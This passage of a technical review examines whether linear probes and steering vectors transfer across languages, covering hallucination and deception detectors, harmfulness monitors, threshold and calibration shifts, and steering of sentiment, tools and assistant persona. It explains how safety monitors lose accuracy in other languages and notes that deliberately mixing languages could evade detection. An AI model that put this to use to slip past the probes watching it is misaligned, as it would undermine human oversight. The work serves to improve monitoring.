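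Pooled training recovered nearly all of the loss, but this is limited evidence for a shared direction, because the pooled detector had seen labeled examples from the target language and a network with 256 hidden units can learn a separate rule for each language. The data from other languages also didn't help on capitals, where the pooled detector matched the native one in Bengali and did slightly worse elsewhere. An operator could use one detector instead of five, but would still have to collect examples in every language. Training a linear probe on four languages and testing it on a fifth would be a better test of what the languages share.

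### Differences between models

The same pair of languages can give opposite results in two models. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested six models on the English originals and Arabic translations of 772 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions.

Their detector measures how much the model's activations and attention patterns change between layers, using cosine similarity and a distance between distributions. A small neural network combines these measurements with several summaries of how confident the model was in each token. The network does not use the activations themselves, and the measurements record the size of changes but not their direction, so success with this detector is only indirect evidence about shared directions in the residual stream.

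The test is also slightly easier than a true zero-shot one, because the researchers used the unlabeled test questions in the target language to rescale each language's features separately. They did this because token probabilities were systematically lower in Arabic.

| Model | English to Arabic | Native Arabic | Arabic to English | Native English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
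| SILMA 9B | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

With 193 test questions, gaps of a few hundredths mean little, but the best and worst models differ by much more than that. Phi-4-mini's detectors showed no measurable loss when transferred between English and Arabic in either direction, while SILMA's fell below chance in both. Aya's kept 90% of the native advantage from English to Arabic but only 22% from Arabic to English.

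ALLaM and SILMA, the two models tuned specifically for Arabic, had the two lowest scores from English to Arabic. Alansari and colleagues suggest that this specialised training left the models' Arabic and English representations less aligned. Two models are too few to establish that, but SILMA, whose native detectors worked in both languages, shows that knowing a language well does not guarantee transfer.

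Changing the questions can also make a detector less accurate, even when the language stays the same. Alansari and colleagues also trained detectors on HalluScore, a different set of Arabic questions, and tested them on the Arabic TruthfulQA. Averaged over the six models, native detectors scored 0.75 there, those trained on HalluScore 0.68, and those trained on English 0.63. Changing the questions lowered the score by 0.07, more than half the 0.12 drop from changing the language. When a study changes both at once, its results don't show how much of the drop comes from each.

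Probes may transfer better in larger models, at least for grammar. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) damaged copies of 50,000 English sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained linear probes to tell the originals from the damaged copies, chose the best layer on English data, and applied the probes to sentences that linguists and native speakers use to test grammar in six other languages. The best layers were again generally in the middle of the model.

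With Gemma 2 9B, the English probe scored 0.83 in Swedish, 0.73 in Dutch, 0.70 in Italian and Japanese, 0.67 in Chinese and 0.65 in Russian. With the smaller Gemma 2 2B, it scored between 0.61 and 0.69. The larger Llama model also did better than the smaller one in every language except Russian, where it scored 0.01 lower.

These scores are low, and it is hard to say why. A score of 0.65 in Russian could reflect poor transfer or a test on which no probe would do well. Comparison with a native probe would help separate the two, but Wang and colleagues mainly compare the transferred probe with the probability that the model assigns to a sentence, which is a baseline rather than a ceiling. That comparison does show that something useful carried over, because sentence probability scored only 0.47 in Russian and 0.58 in Chinese with the same model. Sentence probability was better than the transferred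 probe at one task, picking the grammatical sentence from closely matched Dutch pairs.

Grammar probes transferred better when trained on English than on other languages, unlike the probes in the tests on factual answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the amount of English in the pretraining text may explain this. They also checked that the grammar probe was not simply detecting unlikely sentences. In English, it was worse than sentence probability at telling plausible statements from implausible ones, as a probe for grammar should be.

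### Scores close to 1.0

A near-perfect score in a new language may reflect a good match between the two languages' directions, or simply an easy test. The earlier model of spherical clouds shows how much an easy test can hide. With class means d standard deviations apart,

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. A transferred probe whose cosine with the native one is 0.5 keeps half of the separation. The resulting loss depends on how far apart the classes were:

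| Separation of the classes | Native probe | Transferred probe, cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| 12 standard deviations | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The directions are 60 degrees apart in all three rows, but the last test cannot detect the mismatch. A monitor that passed a test like this could still do badly on subtler cases in the same language.

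This is one reason to be cautious about the high scores for Hinglish, the mix of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia type. For *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) made synthetic Hinglish from 2,242 Hindi reading-comprehension questions and their passages by replacing some of the nouns, verbs and similar words with English ones from a dictionary. Singh then trained linear probes on the residual stream of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using either the Hindi questions or a matched set of 1,190 English ones.

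On Hinglish, probes trained on Hindi scored 0.94 to 0.99, those trained on English 0.88 to 0.94, and those trained on Hinglish itself 0.89 to 0.98. The Hindi probe scored higher than the Hinglish probe in four of the six combinations of model and token position.

Overlap between the training and test questions helps to explain that last result. Every Hinglish test question is a Hindi training question with some words changed, so the Hindi probes had already trained on a close copy of each test item, while Singh tested the native probes on questions they had not trained on. With only 2,242 training examples and activations of several thousand entries, a linear probe can nearly memorise its data. A fair comparison would keep all versions of a question on the same side of the train-test split.

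The English probes are less exposed to this problem but have another. In all six combinations, they ranked Hinglish answers better than native probes ranked English ones. For Llama 3.1 at the last token of the answer, the scores were 0.92 for Hinglish and 0.81 for English. This is most likely because right and wrong answers were easier to separate in Hinglish.

The marking may be responsible, because Singh counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer. By that standard, Mistral 7B got 17 of the 2,242 Hindi questions right and Qwen2.5 7B got 3.3% right, although the answers were in the accompanying passages. Some answers may have been marked wrong because of their wording or spelling, which a probe could detect without any information about truth. Even if the marking is sound, an AUROC based on 17 correct answers is unreliable. The Hinglish results make it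 unlikely that probes fail completely on this kind of text, but they do not establish how small the loss in performance is.

The highest scores come from a test of deception. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) had Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model, answer questions about capital cities honestly or lie in a role-play. The probe was a logistic regression that separated lies from honest answers. Its inputs were each activation's cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral English prompts, rather than the raw activation. Trained only on English, it scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Nyoma reports no probes trained in those four languages, but none could have scored higher.

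The prompts for lying were longer than the honest ones, so the probe might have detected length. To rule this out, Nyoma added neutral filler to the honest prompts until both kinds averaged 72.9 tokens. The scores stayed at 1.000 in all four languages.

Even with the length matched, a more serious difference remains. The lying prompts asked the model to play a fiction game and the honest ones did not, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the game. The model may well represent a role-play instruction similarly in English and Russian, but that would not show that it represents deception similarly in both. A classifier given only the text of the prompts could probably have separated them as well.

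Other experiments in the same paper support this suspicion. When Nyoma trained on role-play lies and tested on lies from a bluffing game, without changing the language, the average AUROC fell to 0.87 within a model family and 0.82 between families. Steering the 1.5B model with the direction that separated lies from honest answers produced what Nyoma describes as "fiction-mode text", such as "Snowfall" for Everest, rather than coherent lies.

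A harder test would be to train the probe on English role-play lies and test it on Russian bluffing lies. It would be better still if the honest and deceptive cases shared one prompt and the model itself chose whether to lie. An AUROC of 0.85 under those conditions would be stronger evidence than the current 1.000.

### Correctness, deception and harm

Only Nyoma's experiment directly concerns deception, and in it the model was instructed to lie. The work on French, South Asian languages, Arabic and Hinglish concerns factual correctness, and Wang and colleagues study grammar. Evidence on whether a probe can recognise harmful requests comes from other work, including harmfulness probes in African languages and OmniGuard, a classifier that detects harmful prompts from a model's internal representations.

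The results on correctness may not carry over to deception, because detecting the two could depend on different signals. Sequence likelihood is a strong competitor to correctness probes, which suggests that much of what these probes detect is uncertainty. A model that does not know a country's capital is usually uncertain, but one that knows the capital and deliberately names another city may not be. A probe that ranks honest mistakes well in ten languages could therefore miss deliberate lies in all of them, including the language it was trained in.

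Harmfulness also differs in being mostly a property of the request, so a probe can look for it before the model starts to answer. That avoids the problem of answers in different scripts, which probably hurt the detectors of Datta and colleagues. But the probe then depends on how well the model understands the request, and a model that barely understands a language may not represent the harm. In that case the probe would fail whatever language it was trained in, even the one being tested.

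A working monitor needs good calibration as well as good ranking. Kyriakou and colleagues found that calibration could deteriorate sharply in languages where the probe still ranked cases well.

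## Whether thresholds and probabilities carry over between languages

Thresholds and probabilities set on English data usually carry over to other languages less well than rankings do. A probe can rank cases almost perfectly in a new language and still fail at flagging them, because flagging compares each score with a fixed threshold. Correcting the thresholds and probabilities takes at least some data from each language.

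### How an offset breaks an alarm

If a request produces the activation x in English and x + d in another language, where d is a constant offset between the two, a linear probe's score changes from w · x + b to

w · (x + d) + b = (w · x + b) + w · d

If changing the language shifts every activation by the same offset d, the scores of a linear probe with weight vector w all shift by w · d. This leaves the AUROC unchanged but puts the threshold in the wrong place. Two languages can be far apart in activation space and still share a threshold if d is orthogonal to w.

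Suppose English scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for safe requests and 4 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of safe requests and catches about 95% of harmful ones. The table shows how the same threshold performs in languages where every score is two units lower or higher.

| Language | Mean score, safe | Mean score, harmful | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | Safe requests flagged |
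|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 1% |
| Shifted down by 2 | −2 | 2 | 0.998 | 37% | under 0.001% |
| Shifted up by 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.998 | over 99.9% | 37% |

With the upward shift, 10,000 safe requests would set off about 3,700 alarms instead of 100, which an operator would notice quickly. The downward shift is more dangerous because its only visible effect is fewer alarms. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) describes a similar problem in decision systems whose operators had validated the thresholds only in English. Speakers of lower-resource languages got markedly less reliable decisions, and nothing indicated that reliability had dropped.

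Mixing languages in one test set would barely reveal the problem. If half the requests were in English and half in the language with the downward shift, the overall AUROC would still be 0.98. Steering can have the same problem when a method caps activations at a fixed value measured on English text.

The constant offset is a simplification, but it has some support. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) studied multilingual BERT, an older Google model, and proposed that its representation of a sentence is the sum of a language part and a meaning part. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) tested a related idea by moving representations from one language's mean to another's and confining them to the directions in which the second language varies. The share of predicted tokens in the second language rose from 10% to 47%,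 and the share in the original language fell from 75% to 21%. The language means therefore capture much, but not all, of the difference between languages.

### Measuring calibration

Many probes output a probability, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far such probabilities are from the observed frequencies. It sorts the predictions into bins, usually ten of equal width, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of cases that turned out positive:

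ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |average prediction − observed frequency|

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better for both measures.

*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented case to show how the measures differ. In it, a model solves easy problems 75% of the time and hard ones 25% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common.

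| Probe | Prediction, easy | Prediction, hard | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Overconfident | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Accurate | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 |

A probe that always outputs the base rate has a perfect ECE but can't distinguish positive from negative examples, so a low ECE means little without a good AUROC. The Brier score penalises both poor ranking and poor calibration, but it combines them into one number, so a bad score could come from either.

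### Predicting success on mathematics problems in ten languages

In their main experiment, Paganelli and colleagues tested whether a probe can predict how likely a model is to solve a problem before the model starts writing. They used DeepL to translate 3,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, from English into nine languages. Eight configurations of open-weight models each answered every version five times, and the probes were trained to predict the share of correct answers. The probes were linear regressions on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. All translations of a problem stayed on the same side of the train-test split, which avoids the overlap that weakened the Hinglish experiment.

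The English probe was trained on 2,100 English prompts, the pooled probe on 210 prompts in each of the ten languages (2,100 in total), and each native probe on 2,100 prompts in its own language. The table shows averages over the nine languages other than English.

| Model | AUROC: English | AUROC: pooled | AUROC: native | ECE: English | ECE: pooled | ECE: native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.710 | 0.718 | 0.769 | 0.116 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
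| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.741 | 0.766 | 0.778 | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.758 | 0.125 | 0.043 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.739 | 0.743 | 0.755 | 0.118 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.684 | 0.737 | 0.756 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.690 | 0.723 | 0.739 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 0.681 | 0.695 | 0.721 | 0.053 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 0.603 | 0.669 | 0.690 | 0.078 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
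| Mean | 0.697 | 0.724 | 0.746 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.032 |

On average, the English probe kept 80% of the native probe's advantage over chance in ranking, but its calibration error was three times the native probe's. Without using more labeled examples, pooled training cut that error by 38% to 69%, depending on the model, and improved ranking in every model. The average Brier score was 0.171 for the English probe, 0.154 for the pooled one and 0.149 for the native one. Ranking was weakest for gpt-oss at high reasoning, where the English probe kept only about half of the native advantage. That model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so its state at the end of the prompt may hold less information about the outcome.

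The models' success rates varied widely by language. Qwen3 4B solved 72% of the problems in English; 61% to 63% in Chinese, Italian, French and Russian; 53% to 54% in Arabic, Thai and Turkish; 32% in Telugu; and 15% in Swahili. In plots of predicted against observed success, the same prediction from the English probe corresponded to different success rates in different languages.

The English probe's predictions fell in languages where the model did worse, though not by the right amounts. If its average prediction had stayed at the English success rate in every language, its ECE would have averaged at least 0.21, rather than the measured 0.125.

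### What recalibration alone achieved

If the only fault were a misplaced scale, correcting the scale would fix it. Paganelli and colleagues tested this with Platt scaling, which converts a predicted probability p into

p′ = σ(a + c × logit(p))

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and σ is the inverse function, which turns the result back into a probability. The constant a shifts the predictions and c stretches them. Ranking stays the same as long as c is positive.

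The test routed each problem to a model by weighing the model's predicted success against its cost. A separate probe for each of the eight configurations made these predictions from Qwen3 4B's activations. Recalibration lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) for Qwen3 4B only from 0.125 to 0.099, while the pooled probe had an ECE of 0.043 without correction. Results for other models varied. The ECE fell from 0.189 to 0.061 for gpt-oss at low reasoning but rose slightly, from 0.133 to 0.141, for Qwen3.5 4B.

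When cost was ignored, the router solved 80.8% of the problems with English probes, 85.0% after recalibration and 86.6% with pooled probes. Always using gpt-oss at high reasoning solved 85.9%. Across the full range of cost settings, recalibration closed 26% of the gap between English and pooled probes, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 39%.

The gain was modest partly because recalibration cannot improve ranking, and the English probes ranked worse than the pooled ones in this test (average AUROC 0.684, against 0.734). It was also limited because each probe got a single correction for all nine languages. If scores are too high in Thai and too low in French, no single value of a can fix both. A separate correction for each language would better test the offset explanation, but Paganelli and colleagues did not try one.

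The correction used 4,050 labeled prompts (450 problems in each of nine languages), while the pooled probe trained on only 1,890 prompts outside English, so a shortage of labels does not explain the result. However, the pooled probe's designers also used the 450 problems to choose its settings.

### Changes in accuracy and changes in scores

Kyriakou and colleagues found that their French probes lost ranking ability roughly in line with linguistic distance, but that calibration carried over best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate. They suggest that ranking suffers from covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the activations, and calibration from prior shift, a change in the share of answers that are correct.

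Prior shift, here a change in the success rate between languages, can make probabilities badly wrong even if right and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores. Qwen3 4B's success rate is 72% in English and 15% in Swahili. If those distributions stayed the same, a score that meant an 80% chance of success in English would mean only 21% in Swahili. The 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying those by the ratio of the overall odds of success in the two languages (0.170 / 2.52) gives about 0.27 to 1.

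Prior shift affects an alarm less than an offset does. It changes the fraction of alarms that are correct, but not the catch rate or the false-alarm rate. With the threshold of 2.33 from the earlier example, about half of the alarms would be correct in a language where 1 request in 100 is harmful, compared with about 9% in a language where 1 in 1,000 is harmful.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B on MKQA, the set of short factual questions, only partly fit the prior-shift explanation. The table gives the ECE of probes at the last token of the answer.

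| Language | Model's accuracy | French probe | English probe | Native probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38% | 0.16 | – | 0.13 |
| French | 27% | – | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Polish | 26% | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 24% | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Russian | 17% | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Japanese | 14% | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

The English probe's error tends to grow as the model's accuracy falls, but the French probe's error does not. The French probe had an error of 0.54 in Spanish, the closest language to French and one where the model was almost as accurate. In Russian, where the model's accuracy was ten points lower than in French, the French probe had the same error as the native probe. Yet its AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.78 in all five languages.

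A three-point difference in accuracy cannot produce an error of 0.54, so the Spanish scores must have moved. The English probe's error of 0.68 in Japanese also suggests that scores moved. Only 14% of the Japanese answers are right, so an error that large requires an average prediction of at least 0.54. The probe's English error implies an average prediction of 0.51 or lower in English, and prior shift alone would have pushed that average down in Japanese. An offset seems a better explanation than prior shift for the largest errors. Accuracy may predict calibration on average because languages with little training text tend to be both further from English in activation space and harder for the model.

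An offset's size also depends on w, which varies with the random training seed. The French probe's error in Japanese had a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds. An operator could therefore train two probes that look the same in French but have quite different false-alarm rates in Japanese.

Probes at the last token of the question were often better calibrated because they were less confident, but they ranked answers less well. At that position, the French probe's calibration error in Spanish fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.64. The model's own output probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Sequence likelihood ranked Qwen3's answers about as well as the probes or better, but its ECE was between 0.54 and 0.62 in all six languages.

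### Thresholds also fail within English

A probe's scores can also shift between datasets in the same language. When Tsatsos compared two English benchmarks, the catch rate for unsafe prompts fell from 90% on one to between 19% and 34% on the other. If the scores of the unsafe prompts are normally distributed with the same spread in both benchmarks, this fall corresponds to a downward shift of 1.7 to 2.2 standard deviations. The two-unit shift in the earlier example is therefore realistic, although AUROC also fell in Tsatsos's comparison.

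Changing the model can have a similar effect even when the prompts stay the same. On the original models, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded dangerous. On reasoning models trained from those models, the probes flagged 38% to 68%, although their AUROC on these prompts fell by no more than 0.015 and rose in two of the four model families.

The best threshold can also change with writing style. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, had a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and casual online writing. They trained probes on the textbook versions to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the other styles, AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average, but for one model the best threshold ranged from 0.04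 to 1.00. Prior shift cannot be the cause, because exactly half the answers were correct in every style. Some of the range is probably noise, since each estimate used only 200 examples and many thresholds perform about equally well when AUROC is below 0.8.

These probes were also poorly calibrated, with an average expected calibration error of 0.341. Platt scaling reduced the error to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the roughly 100 examples available.

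The experiments on mathematics and factual questions used translations of the same prompts, which helps separate the effect of language from these other causes. Neither experiment tested harmfulness probes, so the offset for harmful requests could be quite different in size.

### Repairs and the data they need

| Repair | Data needed from each language | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
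| Subtract the language's mean activation | Unlabeled text | A constant offset | Changes in spread or direction |
| Reset the threshold | Safe examples | The false-alarm rate | Poor ranking, and an unknown catch rate |
| Recalibrate the probabilities | Labeled examples of both classes | Stated probabilities | Poor ranking |
| Train on pooled languages | Labeled examples of both classes | Ranking and calibration | Languages outside the pool |

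Subtracting the mean is the repair that takes the least work. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* averages the representations of many sentences in a language, then subtracts that average from each new representation. This removes the offset d if d is constant.

However, the sentences used for the averages have to be comparable. If an operator centres English on a training set that is half harmful, and Thai on ordinary traffic that is nearly all safe, every English score in the earlier example moves down by 2 and the Thai scores stay where they were. Thai would then have an offset of +2 relative to English, even if it had none before, and 37% of safe Thai requests would set off an alarm. Averaging translations of the same sentences avoids this.

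For probes that predict correctness, subtracting each language's mean can also remove real information. Qwen3 4B does much worse in Swahili than in English, so its average predicted success should be lower in Swahili. Forcing the averages to match would make the probe overestimate success in Swahili relative to English.

Resetting the threshold requires only safe examples, which are much easier to collect than harmful ones. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) gives a rule for detectors of hidden statistical marks in AI-written text, and the rule works equally well for probes. For a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score that a share α of the negative examples exceed. In the language where scores are two units lower, a rate of 1% gives a threshold of 0.33, which again catches 95% of harmful requests. Estimating a 1% rate takes a fair number of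 examples, because only about ten in 1,000 safe requests will score above the threshold.

Checking whether the probe still catches harmful requests takes harmful examples in the new language. If the two classes were only two standard deviations apart in that language instead of four, the reset threshold would still flag 1% of safe requests but would catch only 37% of harmful ones. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that pass uncertain cases to a person, where anyone who lowers the threshold for one language has to measure the errors at the new setting. It also found that translating the inputs narrowed the gaps between languages, which may be a practical alternative where good translation is available.

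Setting one threshold on all languages together is a poor substitute. Suppose the three languages in the earlier example are equally common, and an operator wants an overall false alarm rate of 1%. The threshold has to rise to 3.88, because nearly all the false alarms come from the language with the upward shift. The monitor then catches 98% of harmful requests in that language, 55% in English and 3% in the language with the downward shift.

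*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) studies text classifiers with a human fallback and recommends setting thresholds separately for each language, never on data pooled across languages. This requires identifying the language first, which is less reliable for low-resource languages. Text that mixes languages has no obvious threshold, and someone trying to avoid detection could mix them on purpose.

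Pooled training takes more resources but corrects more of the errors that arise in transfer. The pooled probe of Paganelli and colleagues was calibrated nearly as well as the native probes, with only 210 labeled prompts per language, a tenth of what each native probe used. Datta and colleagues likewise found that pooled detectors ranked examples nearly as well as native ones, though they did not measure calibration. Pooling also helped across writing styles. In the experiments of Mishra and colleagues, training on all four styles recovered 0.061 of the AUROC lost outside textbook prose.

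Neither multilingual study tested pooled probes on a language outside the pool. Until someone does, an operator adding a language should at least collect safe examples in that language and reset the threshold, even if the probe already covers a dozen other languages.

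## Whether steering vectors for tone, tools and persona work across languages

A steering vector built in one language usually shifts a model's behaviour in the same direction in another language. The size of the shift depends heavily on the model and the language it is writing in, and the cosine similarity between the two languages' vectors predicts it poorly.

Unlike a probe, a steering vector can also make the model switch to another language or produce gibberish, so a test has to check the language and coherence of the output as well as the intended behaviour.

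### Sentiment vectors from English word lists

Few languages have large collections of sentences labeled by sentiment, but word lists are easy to translate. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) therefore built a difference-in-means vector from English words that people had rated very pleasant or very unpleasant. Adding the whole vector often produced gibberish, so they added only the vector entries that a classifier had used to tell the two groups of words apart.

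Three small models then continued 1,000 neutral sentences, such as "He turned on the computer", in each of 11 languages, once while steered towards positive sentiment and once towards negative. A continuation counted as a success only if GPT-4.1 judged that it had the intended sentiment and a language identifier found that it was still in the prompt's language.

The table gives results for eight of the languages, in percent.

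| Language | Gemma 3 4B: success | Gemma 3 4B: right sentiment | Gemma 3 4B: right language | Qwen3 4B: success | Llama 3.2 3B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 95 | 100 | 45 | 66 |
| German | 91 | 92 | 98 | 45 | 54 |
| Chinese | 87 | 91 | 94 | 53 | 34 |
| Indonesian | 82 | 91 | 90 | 43 | 39 |
| Basque | 55 | 56 | 96 | 9 | 20 |
| Hausa | 55 | 61 | 90 | 2 | 9 |
| Javanese | 38 | 63 | 66 | 10 | 5 |
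| Sundanese | 26 | 57 | 50 | 5 | 8 |

On Gemma, the vector worked nearly as well in German as in English, but much less well in the low-resource languages. The model stayed in Basque but often missed the target sentiment, whereas it switched out of Javanese about a third of the time.

Laurent and colleagues never steered with a vector built only from Basque or Javanese words, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the vector's English origin mattered. A native vector might have failed as often. They did try a vector built from all 11 languages' word lists, which raised success on Gemma by 6 points in Basque and 4.3 in Hausa but only 0.1 in Javanese. An English vector with the same length and placement recovered 1.9 of the 4.3 points in Hausa, so nearly half of that gain came from length and placement. Most of the gap between English and the low-resource languages therefore probably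 reflects how poorly these models write those languages.

The Javanese results are also less certain than the English ones. A native speaker agreed with GPT-4.1's judgment on 78% of 150 Javanese continuations, compared with 97% in an English check. For Qwen3 in Javanese, the success rate with the pooled vector was 9% on the chosen entries and 6% on random entries in the same layers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in 100 trials. For Gemma in Hausa, the corresponding rates were 56% and 16%.

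Steering strength may need adjusting for each language. In all three models, the vector built from Javanese words was much shorter than the English one. On Gemma, even the pooled vector was about 2.5 times as long as the Javanese one, and at full strength the model's Javanese broke down. An operator who tunes the strength on English could easily set it too high for a language whose own vector is shorter.

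### Metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm

Idioms often have no direct translation, so figurative language looks harder to steer across languages than sentiment. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for four figures of speech in up to six languages. Each vector was the difference in means between figurative examples and literal image captions. The steered models, four with 8 to 32 billion parameters, continued other literal captions without any instruction about style. A language model then judged whether the intended figure of speech appeared.

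Vectors from other languages raised the average rate of the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4% across 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure of speech. The rise was statistically significant in 233 combinations, and the rate fell significantly in six. Metaphor increased most, from 32.2% to 49.4%, while sarcasm rose only from 1.3% to 2.3%. In one example, a German metaphor vector led Qwen3-8B to describe a kitchen in English as the "heart of the home".

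Liu and colleagues also tested native vectors, which the sentiment experiment lacked. They split each native vector into a part along the average of the other languages' vectors for the same figure of speech and a remainder at right angles to that average. They then steered with the average and the remainder separately, at equal strength. The table shows the percentage of continuations that were figurative, averaged over the four models.

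| Target | No steering | Native vector | Other languages' vectors, one at a time | Average of the other vectors | Remainder of the native vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.9 | 23.1 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 13.8 |
| German | 12.5 | 24.3 | 27.0 | 29.7 | 15.7 |
| Spanish | 9.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 22.8 | 8.1 |
| Italian | 12.4 | 24.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 20.1 |
| Chinese | 14.9 | 23.8 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 20.5 |
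| Bengali | 3.0 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

Across all models and languages, vectors imported from other languages produced 92% of the gain from native vectors. In English, German and Spanish, the imported vectors outperformed the native ones, and averaging them before use improved the results further. The language-specific remainder of the native vectors had no positive effect in English or Spanish, but it kept more than half of the native gain in Italian, Chinese and Bengali. The languages therefore share a usable direction, and some also have a useful component of their own.

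It is less clear what the shared direction represents. Image captions differ from tweets and literary sentences in many ways besides being literal. When Liu and colleagues replaced the captions with literal examples from the figurative datasets, the average gain was still positive. But steering with the average of the vectors for the other three figures of speech also raised the rate of the intended one, so part of the effect may be a general shift towards expressive writing. Steering also made the text less coherent on average, although the share of continuations that were both figurative and reasonably coherent rose.

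Steering vectors from a language can work well in other languages even if vectors from other languages work poorly in it. On Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the rate of figurative language in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, while vectors from other languages lowered the Bengali rate by 0.6. German vectors raised the rate in other languages by 6.7 points, and vectors from other languages raised the German rate by 19.4. The effect probably depends partly on how readily the model writes figuratively in the target language. When the prompt explicitly requested a figure of speech in Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced one 20.8% of the time and Ministral 3 8B 61.1%. Steering in Bengali also worked best on Ministral.

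### Choosing a tool

Models that act as agents call software tools, such as a weather service or a search engine. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged the activations at the end of a few requests for each tool. They subtracted one tool's average from another's to get a steering vector to switch the model between the two. In English, steering with these vectors made the eight models they tested call the chosen tool for 56% to 78% of 210 ordered pairs of tools, depending on the model.

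The test in other languages was much smaller. It used English vectors for five tools and covered ten tool pairs each in Chinese, Japanese, French and Spanish. Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B switched tools in nine or ten of the ten cases in every language. These results are encouraging, but nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from 60% to 98%.

The task also avoids the main difficulty of steering in another language. The tools keep their English names, so the model has to produce the same output whether the request is in English or Japanese. The main experiments steer at the last layer, where a vector can change only the first token of the tool's name. The hallucination detectors of Datta and colleagues had a similar advantage because the answers were multiple-choice letters.

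In the middle layers, the vector switched more English tool calls than a direction that only raises the score of the target tool's name. The vector therefore captures part of the choice of tool, and steering Japanese requests at those layers would better test whether languages share that choice.

### The assistant persona in 31 languages

A chat model normally answers as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make it play another character, including an unscrupulous one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used English text to find a direction that separates the default assistant from other roles. Steering along it can make a model more or less likely to leave the assistant role.

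Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt this direction in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B. They translated 50 questions and the descriptions of 30 roles, such as alien, doctor and hacker. The model answered the questions first as itself and then in each role, and a second model kept only the answers that were fully in character. Each language's direction is the difference between the mean activations for the default answers and for the role answers.

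At layer 32, the cosine with the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969, so sampling noise cannot explain most of the difference. Two Swahili runs agreed less well, at 0.886. The usual correction for this noise divides the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the two figures:

0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

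Even without noise, then, the Swahili and English directions would be about 66 degrees apart.

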